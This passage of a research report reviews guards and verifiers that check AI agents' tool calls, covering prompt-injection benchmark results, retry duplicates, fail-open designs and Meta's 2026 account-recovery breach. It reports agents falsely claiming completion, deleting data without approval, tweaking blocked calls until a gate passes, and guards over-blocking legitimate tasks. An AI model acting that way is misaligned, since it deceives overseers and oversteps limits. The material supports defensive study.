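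Progent, which also appeared in LeanGuard's comparison, controls what each tool call may do. In the version tested here, a language model writes new permissions from each user's request, which works poorly when the request leaves out an important detail. Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, 12 were in two bill-paying tasks where the user hadn't given an account number, and the other four were in refund tasks where the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history. The gate's rule comes from the bank's policy, so it applies however the user words the request.

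*NOMOS* ran this comparison itself and also used Gemma 4 to write Progent's permissions. It notes that Progent's developers reported a much better result for automatically written permissions, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell by about 3 points. A stronger model might therefore close much of the gap. The difference in tasks completed without an attack, 70.8% against 62.5%, isn't statistically significant.

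### When the agent has to act on what it reads

The bill is an unusual case in banking, where most users name the recipient or have paid them before. In other jobs, acting on things the agent has just read is most of the work. The researchers wrote similar policies for AgentDojo's three other sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no gate → gate | Tasks completed without an attack, no gate → gate |
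|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In team messaging, a user might ask the agent to summarize an article a colleague posted. The agent must then open a link the user never named, which an attacker might also want it to do. The gate therefore blocked most legitimate work, and the agent completed only 3 of 21 tasks.

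This makes the rule a poor choice for a messaging assistant, even if it works well at a bank. An operator could also accept people and channels from the company's own records, but the researchers didn't test whether this would let attacks through again.

Even deciding whether a user has named something can be difficult for code. In one office task, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, though only as the number of a list item.

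### Why LeanGuard blocked so much legitimate work

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in many kinds of application. Direct attacks come in the user's message, and indirect attacks in content the agent reads. Across five Qwen models, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

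Most of that loss came from the test setup. The agent was allowed to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything, and it had no way to obtain the customer's confirmation. LeanGuard therefore had no evidence that could justify a change, so it refused even changes the customer wanted.

| Domain | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard → guard | Direct attacks that succeeded, no guard → guard |
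|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Computer files | 22.2% → 3.0% | not tested |

The agents failed 1,918 legitimate runs with the guard that they completed without it. In 992 of these, the guard blocked a medical agent from registering the patient, so the rest of the task couldn't go ahead. In another 810, the agent needed to make a change it had no permission or confirmation for. The guard stopped 103 more because it couldn't determine what a call would do or lacked other necessary information. It didn't intervene in the remaining 13.

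The drop to 12.5% is therefore not a fair estimate of LeanGuard's effect for an operator who lets customers confirm changes. The protection figures have the same problem, because a guard that refuses every change also blocks the changes an attacker wants. Telecom is the most encouraging result, since the agent completed as many tasks as before. But those tasks rarely required a change, so the result doesn't show how well the guard separates changes the customer wants from those she doesn't. These rates also exclude a few thousand runs that the benchmark couldn't score, and more of those runs had the guard on than off.

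Attacks still succeeded in 289 guarded runs, although the guard allowed no changes in any of them. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong bill amount, a false statement about company policy or a manipulated diagnosis. An operator would need a separate check on the agent's replies to catch these.

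## What happens when a tool call or the checker itself fails?

A tool call can succeed even if the agent never receives a reply, so an agent that retries a refund can pay the customer twice. Checking the account before retrying usually prevents this, but not if the first request is still in progress. When the checker itself fails, the surrounding program has to either allow the call or block it, and designers have made different choices.

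### A refund that pays twice

Suppose a shop's policy allows a $40 refund on a $100 order because one item arrived damaged. The customer agrees, and the agent calls the refund tool. The payment system pays the $40, but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout.

| | Agent retries at once | Agent reads the account first |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Pays $40, no reply arrives | Pays $40, no reply arrives |
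| Next step | Sends the refund again | Looks up refunds on the order |
| Result | Pays another $40 | Finds the refund and stops |
| Total paid | $80 | $40 |

A payment system can easily block a second full refund of the same charge, but two partial refunds look like two ordinary requests. A gate or verifier might also approve both, because the item arrived damaged and the customer said yes.

A call can also take only partial effect, as when a batch of four changes stops after two. Or it can succeed while the next lookup returns old data, because some systems take minutes to show a change. An operation is atomic if it either takes full effect or has no effect. These failures are non-atomic, so the agent can't tell from the reply what happened.

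### A wrapper that checks before it retries

In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool:

1. The wrapper sends the call with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper accepts it.
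3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and uses a read-only check to see whether the intended result is there. The check returns true, false or unknown.
4. If the result is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper resends the call with the same key. If the check can't tell, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The check has to cover the whole result. For an invoice, it tests whether the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, since a test for the row alone would accept a half-written record. Someone has to write a check like this for every tool, because a program can't infer the intended result from the call.

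The researchers used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times per set-up at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. At the low level, the simulator had a 5% chance of causing a timeout, 5% for an outdated read, 3% for a partial change and 2% for a conflict with someone else's change. At the high level, these chances were 35%, 25%, 15% and 10%.

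| Task and fault level | Success, no wrapper → wrapper | Runs with a duplicate, no wrapper → wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

These results exaggerate the benefit for an ordinary agent because the agent without the wrapper had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its table gives p = 0.050 and p = 0.062 for the customer task at the low and medium levels. A run with a duplicate could also count as a success, so the success rate alone would hide much of the problem.

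A separate test on the customer task compared three set-ups at the medium level. Blind retries led to duplicates in about 42% of runs, the full wrapper in 28%, and a version that checked but never retried in 20%. The check-only version also had the highest success rate, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

### When reading the account isn't enough

Reading the account prevents a second refund only if the first one already appears there. The table shows how much the customer receives in each case when the agent can't tell which case applies.

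| What happened to the first request | Account shows | Retry at once | Read, then retry if missing | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | No refund | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| It succeeded and the reply got lost | The refund | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| It is still in progress | No refund | $80 | $80 | $40 |
| It succeeded, but the account view is out of date | No refund | $80 | $80 | $40 |

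Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) argue in *RetryBench* that a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if there is proof that the first request has ended without an effect and can't have one later. An account that shows no refund is not such proof.

Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that more careful checking can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a request times out. It might never take effect, or it might take effect after a long delay, and until it does, every lookup returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request never takes effect must retry at some point, say within ten minutes. If a delayed request takes longer than that, the agent has seen the same evidence, so it retries and creates a duplicate. Avoiding this requires an idempotency key, a known limit on how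 long requests can take, or leaving the task unfinished until someone knows what happened.

Li then tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. The six strongest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, created duplicates in only 0.5% of cases where a reply got lost after a timeout, because they usually checked before retrying. They created duplicates in 56% of cases where the first request was still in progress. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, and the agent saw only an ordinary success message.

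Idempotency keys made a large difference. Here are the results for four models, three of them among the strongest six:

| Fault | Duplicates when few tools accept keys | Duplicates when all non-repeatable changes accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Server reports an error, but the change succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stops halfway | 25% | 0% |
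| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents that retried a delayed request with its original key created no duplicates in 432 attempts. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

Having code attach the key and keep it unchanged is safer. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt showed no other key. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct one in only 10 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the correct key.

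Waiting before checking works if requests have a short, known time limit. In Li's tests, when delayed requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to the correct outcome 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to the correct outcome only 84% of the time, compared with 92% when using keys with no added wait.

A lookup that can miss a recent change may be worse than none. When a change was unsafe to repeat, the strongest models created duplicates in 28 to 31% of cases if they could look it up, but in 13% if they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the truth, so the advantage of having no lookup would probably be smaller in practice.

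Li also gave four models a check before each retry, similar to the wrapper's. It changed the rate of correct outcomes by at most one percentage point for three of them and raised it from 59% to 62% for the weakest. Newer agents already do most of this checking themselves. Automatic retries by the software that sends the requests, a common default, cut the rate of correct outcomes from 72% to 50%. An operator should turn these retries off for mutating calls that don't have keys.

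All these rates come from conversations in which Li deliberately caused a fault, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in normal use. But operators can't rely on agents to report duplicates, because in 90% of the main experiment's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### When the record changes after the check

An action can also be wrong even when every call works. Suppose an airline's agent reads a reservation at 2:55 p.m. and sees that the customer booked at 3 p.m. the day before. The customer is still allowed to cancel under the 24-hour rule, but she takes ten minutes to decide. By the time she says yes, she no longer qualifies under that rule. Someone else with access to her account could also change the booking while she is deciding.

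Security researchers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A gate that reads the clock and the reservation just before the cancellation keeps the gap very short. A verifier that relies on earlier lookups can make the same mistake as the agent. The airline tasks in τ²-bench fix the time at 3 p.m., so their scores don't measure how often a deadline passes during a conversation.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes three defenses for agents that leave a gap between a check and the action that follows it. The first rewrites the prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan such a gap. The second has GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools in advance, then stops the agent and alerts the user if the agent calls a pair in the risky order. The third combines the check and the action in a single tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026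 survey, the three together reduced the rate of such gaps only from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

A combined tool works well for eligibility, but the customer still needs time to see the details and answer before the change is made. The receiving software can help by accepting a change only if the record still matches the agent's information. In Li's simulated ticket service, for example, an agent can include the status it last read, and the service rejects the update if the status has changed.

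### How LeanGuard records calls

LeanGuard deals with both outdated approvals and lost replies. Sankar and colleagues describe the process for a change that needs the customer's consent:

1. The program takes a snapshot of the relevant data and computes a digest from it, a short code that identifies this version.
2. It ties the customer's confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the details she saw and that version of the data.
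3. The guard accepts the confirmation only if all of these still match and nobody has used or revoked it.
4. If the guard allows the call, the program records it as sent before sending it.
5. Afterward, the program records whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.

If someone changes the order after the customer approves the $40 refund, its version no longer matches the one she approved, and the agent has to ask her again. Under the policies in DTap, a benchmark of attacks, a confirmation for a sensitive change also expires after ten minutes. The order can still change unnoticed in the brief gap between the snapshot and the refund, unless the software receiving the call also checks the version.

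Because the program records each call before sending it, a refund is in the log even if the reply gets lost, and the agent can't reuse the customer's confirmation to send it again. If the program recorded only successful calls, a second attempt would look like the first. A refund with an unknown outcome still counts against any refund limit, and the program doesn't retry it automatically.

This protects the shop from paying twice, but it can leave the customer without a refund if the first request never arrived. Someone still has to find out what happened. Sankar and colleagues don't report a test with lost replies, so it's unclear how often this would occur or how agents would handle it.

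### Should a broken checker let the call through?

A gate can crash on unexpected data, and a verifier's model call can time out. When this happens, a fail-open system lets the agent's tool call through, while a fail-closed system blocks it.

| System | If the check breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four-gate suite | Records the error and allows the call | A faulty gate shouldn't block permitted actions |
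| PolicyGuide | Lets the conversation continue | An error shouldn't stop the agent from working |
| LeanGuard | Denies the call | Missing evidence shouldn't count as permission |

Reddy and colleagues designed the four-gate suite to fail open, which makes sense for an experiment on whether gates help agents complete tasks. In a real deployment, failing open can let a rule stop working without customers or the agent noticing. An operator who chooses this design should set an alert for gate errors.

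Failing closed makes faults easier to notice, but customers suffer when a fault blocks their requests. In LeanGuard's tests on the customer-service tasks, 72 of the 1,702 blocked calls (4%) were blocked because of a software fault involving the precision of prices, not because of the policy. If a shared component such as the database connection fails, a fail-closed guard could block every change at once.

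A simple calculation can help an operator choose. Let p be the chance that the call is forbidden, H the harm if a forbidden call goes through, and D the cost of delaying a permitted one. Failing closed is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

Suppose 5% of refund calls are forbidden and delaying a permitted one costs $5 in staff time. If a wrongful refund costs $200, failing closed avoids an expected loss of $10 per call and costs an average of $4.75 in delays, so it is better by $5.25. For a $20 refund, it avoids an expected loss of only $1, so failing open is better. The chance of a forbidden call may be higher than usual when the checker breaks, because an attacker could try to crash it.

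Failing open therefore suits small credits, changes that are easy to reverse, and lookups that don't expose private data. Failing closed suits large payments, deletions and most cancellations. An operator can set the failure behavior separately for each tool.

Some actions should remain available even when all others are blocked. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, fails closed for ordinary actions but allows a few emergency actions under a separate policy, such as stopping or asking a human for help. A customer-service agent could similarly keep the ability to transfer the customer to a person. *AuthGuard-R* also warns that the robot must not carry out the model's command just because the component that authorizes commands has crashed. A fail-closed rule inside that component has no effect if the surrounding program skips the component when it isn't running.

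The version of PolicyGuide that Kang and colleagues evaluated is advisory and lets a resent call through even when the verifier works, so making it fail closed would not alone guarantee a block. In 13 further tests, they made the verifier crash after a block, and all 13 retries went through. They suggest blocking repeated attempts and failing closed where an operator needs stricter control, and they advise against using PolicyGuide as the only safeguard for high-stakes actions.

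## What do the checks cost?

The biggest drawback of a check can easily be that it blocks legitimate tasks. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 36 of 50 airline tasks in all four trials without ToolGuard's code checks, but only 29 with them. The computing burden is smaller. Code checks take microseconds per decision, and the most expensive verifier described here costs about half a dollar per conversation. Someone also has to keep the rules correct, but there is little evidence on how much work that takes.

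### Why many blocks are wrong

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 mutating calls, 50 of which violate the policy. A check catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate calls. On average, it blocks 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 violations and 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 legitimate calls. The check classifies 95% of all calls correctly, but half of its blocks are wrong because legitimate calls outnumber violations 19 to 1.

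The share of wrong blocks depends heavily on how often the agent attempts something forbidden:

| Calls that break the policy | Violations stopped | Legitimate actions blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |

Nearly half of τ²-bench's airline tasks call for a refusal, so the share of a check's blocks that are wrong is probably smaller there than it would be with ordinary customers. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate calls, the rate Anthropic reported for its coding verifier, it would stop only 3.8 legitimate actions in the 5% case, and 7% of its blocks would be wrong.

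### What happens after a block

A wrong block makes the customer's task fail only if the agent can't recover from it. If agents recover from 90% of the 47.5 wrong blocks, about 5 legitimate actions are lost, compared with 38 if they recover from 20%. Recovery also matters after many correct blocks. When an agent skips a lookup, the block is correct, but the customer may still be entitled to the change once the agent has done the lookup.

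Resending a blocked call unchanged is a poor way to recover. Code gives the same answer to the same call on the same data, so the agent has to change the call or the data first. A verifier might give a different answer, but resending also gives forbidden calls more chances to pass. If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of missing a violation on each attempt, an agent that sends a forbidden call up to three times has a 14% chance of getting it through.

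LeanGuard's results suggest that a check's effect on task success depends partly on the agent. With explanations after each block, the overall effect wasn't significant, but Sankar and colleagues report that success rose by 4.4 points for Qwen3.5-2B and fell by 6.5 points for the much larger Qwen3.8-27B. One possible reason is that a more capable agent would complete more legitimate changes, so wrong blocks prevent more successes.

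### The Verifier Tax study

In March 2026, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested how blocking affects safety and success in the original τ-bench. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times each, with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 conversations. They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling.** The model acts directly, with no check.
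- **Triad.** The same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the reply or tool call, and a verifier judges it using general rules.
- **Triad-Safety.** The design is the same, but the verifier also has specific policy rules, such as when the agent must authenticate the customer.

After a rejection, the actor reads the verifier's criticism and tries again. If the verifier rejects three attempts in one turn, the program lets the third through, so these verifiers can't be relied on to block every attempt they reject.

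The researchers counted a successful conversation as unsafe if the agent made a change before authenticating the customer or without explicit confirmation, or if it used an identifier with no proper source. The table shows the overall success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets.

| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
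| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The verifiers barely changed overall success, and safe success stayed very low. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden calls in retail. They conclude that verifiers can identify violations, but agents can't then find a permitted alternative.

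In one conversation, the verifier works as intended. A customer says he booked 10 hours ago and wants a full refund, but the record shows an older booking on a basic economy ticket without insurance. The agent reads the record and still plans to refund him. After the verifier rejects this plan, the agent explains the policy, still refuses when he insists, and transfers him to a human, which is the correct outcome.

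The evidence that agents recover badly is weaker than it looks, because these agents usually failed even when there was nothing to recover from. With a verifier, they succeeded in 21.3% of conversations that had no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% of those that had only rejections, so a rejection by itself made little apparent difference. The success rate was 13.1% in conversations with only tool errors and 7.7% in those with both.

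The safety figures also look doubtful. The audit counted identifiers that the agent hadn't retrieved from the system, which, taken literally, includes an order number the customer supplied. It flagged such identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. That is hard to reconcile with the verifier intercepting 94.1% of violations, particularly because only 28 conversations in the whole study reached the limit of three rejections. The verifier may have been good at catching only the kinds of violation it checked for.

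**The effect of conversation length.** Sah and colleagues varied how many turns an agent could take, not how long the required procedure was. These are the airline success rates:

| Turns allowed | GPT-OSS-20B, Tool-Calling → Triad-Safety | GLM-4-9B, Tool-Calling → Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% → 9.3% | 2.7% → 3.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% → 20.7% | 14.7% → 14.0% |
| 15 | 22.7% → 22.0% | 22.0% → 20.7% |
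| 30 | not allowed | 28.7% → 25.3% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, checking lowered success by 6.7 points under a tight turn limit, but the gap had almost closed by 15 turns. With GLM-4-9B, a small gap appeared only in longer conversations, and it is within the margin of error. The 15-turn results are also inconsistent, because another table lists GLM-4-9B's success without a verifier as 17.3%, which would put the agent with the verifier ahead. In separate retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B's success rose from 3.2% to 5.2% when the limit went from 15 turns to 30, but raising it to 80 brought no further gain, evidently because extra turns don't help an agent that can't work out what to do.

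The clearest drawback in the study is the extra computing. Triad and Triad-Safety made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as Tool-Calling and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. But part of this increase came from the planner, and the verifier checked every reply and lookup as well as the changes. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), notes that nobody has independently replicated the study and rates the certainty of its findings as very low. The study is therefore weak evidence about the drawbacks of adding a verifier to a capable agent.

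### How ToolGuard blocked too much

The comparison in *PolicyGuard* gives a better idea of how many legitimate tasks a check can cause agents to fail, because its agents were much more capable. The table shows its airline results without a check and with ToolGuard.

| Agent | pass^4 | Refusal tasks always passed, of 24 | Change tasks always passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 |
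| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.58 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 → 0.44 | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 |

Pass^4 rose 6 points for GPT 5.4 but fell 14 for Claude and 4 for Gemini. Claude had reliably completed the most changes, but it no longer completed eight of them reliably. Average success fell for all three agents, from 64.0% to 57.5% for GPT 5.4, from 81.5% to 58.5% for Claude and from 70.0% to 51.0% for Gemini. GPT 5.4's gain in pass^4 therefore came from passing and failing the same tasks more consistently.

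ToolGuard blocked 71 to 79% of attempted mutating calls, compared with 37 to 58% for PolicyGuard. Across 200 conversations, the number of changes Claude carried out fell from 168 to 59. The drop in completed change tasks shows that many of the blocked changes were correct, though some were presumably wrong.

PolicyGuard's developers attribute the losses to over-blocking and to ToolGuard's fixed error messages. In their view, an agent that gets the same message each time tends to retry blindly, while PolicyGuard's message names the missing step. On change tasks, ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8 messages per conversation and PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8. Gemini retried blocked calls less persistently, which may be why it completed the fewest changes.

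With ToolGuard, agents also skipped required lookups in a larger share of the changes that went through. For Claude, the share rose from 14.7% to 35.5%. The developers suggest that agents altered a call's arguments until it passed, without doing the missing lookup.

These results come from the developers of a rival system, who had more reason to make their own system perform well. They used ToolGuard's public code and a human-checked list of which rules apply to which tools, but unlike the original design, the version they tested had no access to the conversation. The differences in pass^4 are also small in absolute terms, at three more tasks for GPT 5.4, seven fewer for Claude and two fewer for Gemini.

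Hashemi Rad and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a retail test with manipulative customers. ToolGuard improved the combined score for refusals and legitimate requests more than a PolicyGuard-style verifier did. The risk of over-blocking with code therefore depends on the particular rules and setting.

### Time and money

The cost of running a check depends mainly on whether it calls a model and how often. The table gives airline figures, and each time covers a whole simulated conversation.

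| Check | When it runs | Verifier calls per conversation | Average time, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled gate in *NOMOS* | Every tool call | 0 | 20.1 s → 21.3 s |
| PolicyGuard-style verifier in *NOMOS* | Mutating calls | 1.4 | 20.1 s → 37.1 s |
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 | Mutating calls | 1.3 | 32.4 s → 45.3 s |
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 | Every customer message | 7.6 | 5.8 times as long |

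*NOMOS* compares its compiled gate with its own version of PolicyGuard's verifier. The verifier made 347 model calls in 250 conversations, and those conversations took 74% longer on average than conversations with the gate. The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision and called no model. Task success was about the same with either check. When the verifier ran on a local model, however, pass^5 was 16.0%, compared with 32.0% for the gate. An operator that can't send customer data to an outside provider may therefore have a stronger reason to use code for the checks.

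*PolicyGuard*'s own measurements show a similar delay. A typical check took 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11.3 with Claude and 19.2 with Gemini. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as verifier, a check took 2.6 seconds, and the average conversation was hardly longer than without checks.

Adding PolicyGuard increased the cost of each airline conversation by one or two cents. The cost of 200 conversations rose from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT 5.4, from $47.07 to $50.26 with Claude and from $18.48 to $19.86 with Gemini.

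ToolGuard's code calls no model, yet it cost more than PolicyGuard with two of the three agents. It cost $58.76 with Claude and $21.45 with Gemini, because blocked agents kept talking and trying again. Its functions also made an estimated 7 to 10 extra database lookups per conversation on change tasks. The cost of each decision doesn't include the longer conversations or the extra lookups.

PolicyGuide is much more expensive because it runs before the agent answers each customer message. Kang and colleagues report verifier fees of $0.40 per conversation in airline, $0.34 in retail and $0.56 in telecom. Conversations took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long, with each verifier call adding roughly 20 seconds. Customers might accept that delay in text chat but would find it hard to tolerate on the phone. Most of the verifier's input was the same each time and qualified for a cheaper rate, so about 70%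 of the fees were for its long written assessments, and shortening those is the obvious way to save money.

Whether the checks are worth their price depends on how many more tasks the agent completes. The table shows the extra fees divided by the gain in average success with GPT 5.4. PolicyGuard's fees include extra agent turns, while PolicyGuide's cover only the verifier.

| Check | Extra fees per 100 conversations | Extra successes per 100 | Cost per extra success |
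|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard, airline | $1.13 | 7.0 | $0.16 |
| PolicyGuide, airline | $40 | 13.5 | $2.96 |
| PolicyGuide, telecom | $56 | 48.2 | $1.16 |
| PolicyGuide, retail | $34 | 0.9 | $38 |

If each failed conversation costs an operator $5 in staff time, PolicyGuide pays for itself in the airline and telecom domains but not in retail, where the gain could easily be due to chance. PolicyGuard is better value in the airline domain. These calculations leave out the value of preventing a forbidden action, which could be far more than $5, and the cost of making customers wait.

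### Keeping the rules correct

Compiling the airline policy in *NOMOS* took 40 model calls, which cost nothing extra on the company's own hardware and $1.02 with a commercial model. *NOMOS* reports the cost of the 16 handwritten rules only as "engineer time", without giving the hours.

People also have to write the conditions that compiled rules test, and they may need to write more when an operator adds a new kind of task. The researchers wrote four conditions for banking, but these couldn't express a rule about links in messages. When they compiled a team-messaging policy with the same four, 18.1% of attacks still succeeded. They had to add two more conditions and another automatic check on the compiled rules to reduce this to zero, and the resulting gate blocked most legitimate messaging tasks.

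Generated checklists need review too. Besides the overly strict items, the hand check of PolicyGuard's airline checklist found errors that the automatic review had missed. The checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. It left out the rule against changing cabin after part of the trip has been flown, and it gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four.

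Whenever the policy changes, the checks may need updating too. Suppose the airline extends its cancellation window from 24 to 48 hours. An operator that relies on the prompt edits one sentence. A verifier that reads the policy gets the new rule immediately, but its checklist may still contain the old one. A gate keeps applying the 24-hour limit until someone changes the code, so the agent may promise a customer a cancellation that the gate then blocks. If the airline shortened the window instead, an outdated gate would allow forbidden cancellations without raising an error. Operators can reduce this risk by storing the limit in one place that both the prompt and the gate use, and by replaying old conversations against the new rules before they go live.

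## Where have verification steps failed in deployed systems?

In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts because Meta's recovery software failed to compare an email address with the one on file. In two other incidents that year, agents deleted data without the approval they had been told to get. The Meta case is the best documented because the company reported it to state attorneys general. The main evidence for the other two is what the person who lost data reported.

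### Meta's account recovery tool

In March, Meta (2026) launched an AI support assistant that could answer questions and act on accounts, and the company listed password resets among the assistant's tasks. Meta had also started using the assistant to help people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada.

Anyone can claim to be locked out of an account, so a recovery tool has to establish that the person asking is the owner. An ordinary password reset does this by sending a link to an email address already on file, which only the owner should be able to read. This is a state-decidable rule, and a program can test it with one comparison:

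`requested_email in account.emails_on_file`

Meta's software should have checked that an address belonged to the account before sending a reset link to it. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in "a separate code path" meant that the system didn't properly verify the address. When someone gave an address that had never belonged to the account, the system still sent the reset link there.

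The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach affected 20,225 people. According to the notices, it began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, and users were notified on 19 June. The true number of stolen accounts may be somewhat lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound, because some owners may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts.

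Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite internal documents that give a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The other 14,000 may include accounts that the attackers couldn't enter even after resetting the passwords.

Meta did not notice the flaw for 44 days. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that instructions for exploiting it began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta discovered it. This suggests that publicity, rather than its own monitoring, alerted the company. The software probably treated wrongful resets as ordinary successes, as any permissive tool would.

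In its March announcement, Meta described another AI system that stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Many of these attacks fit that pattern, but Meta doesn't mention the system in its letter.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, did stop attackers who had reset a password from logging in. Some early reports, including Quartz (2026), wrongly reported that the flaw let attackers bypass it. Meta's letter contradicts this, and according to KrebsOnSecurity, the attackers themselves said that their method failed on accounts with this protection. The check worked because it ran at login and didn't depend on the reset being legitimate, but it protected only users who had chosen to turn it on.

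### Did the attackers persuade the chatbot?

A Meta spokesperson told Isaac and Tan that "internal back-end checks failed" when hackers used Meta's AI assistant to take over Instagram accounts, and that the AI agent wasn't the cause. Early press accounts described a chatbot that was easily fooled. The first, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, relied on videos and screenshots that hackers had shared. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* said attackers persuaded the assistant to hand over accounts, and cited experts who called this a prompt injection. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, quoted Meta's explanation but still wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot.

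Meta's explanation, that an ordinary bug was to blame, is the more convincing account of why the links went out. It appears in a formal notice to a state authority, identifies a specific fault, and fits what the attackers showed. A video of a chatbot complying with a request can't show whether the chatbot abandoned a rule or never had one to apply. Meta does have an interest in blaming an ordinary bug, because it is selling AI agents to other businesses.

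Both explanations could be true, though. The assistant may have passed on any address a stranger gave it, while the code behind it failed to reject the wrong ones. In that case, "functioned as intended" is true only if Meta intended the code to do all the checking. It is unclear from the letter whether the assistant was also instructed to verify the owner.

This difference affects the remedy. If persuasion was the problem, Meta should make the assistant harder to persuade, through training, a stricter prompt or a second model that reviews each reset. These measures would reduce the number of successful attacks, but attackers can keep trying. If the assistant refused 99% of false requests and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

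If the problem was that nothing compared the requested address with those on file, Meta should add that check in code. The software would then send links only to addresses on file, so an attacker who fooled the assistant still would not gain access to the account.

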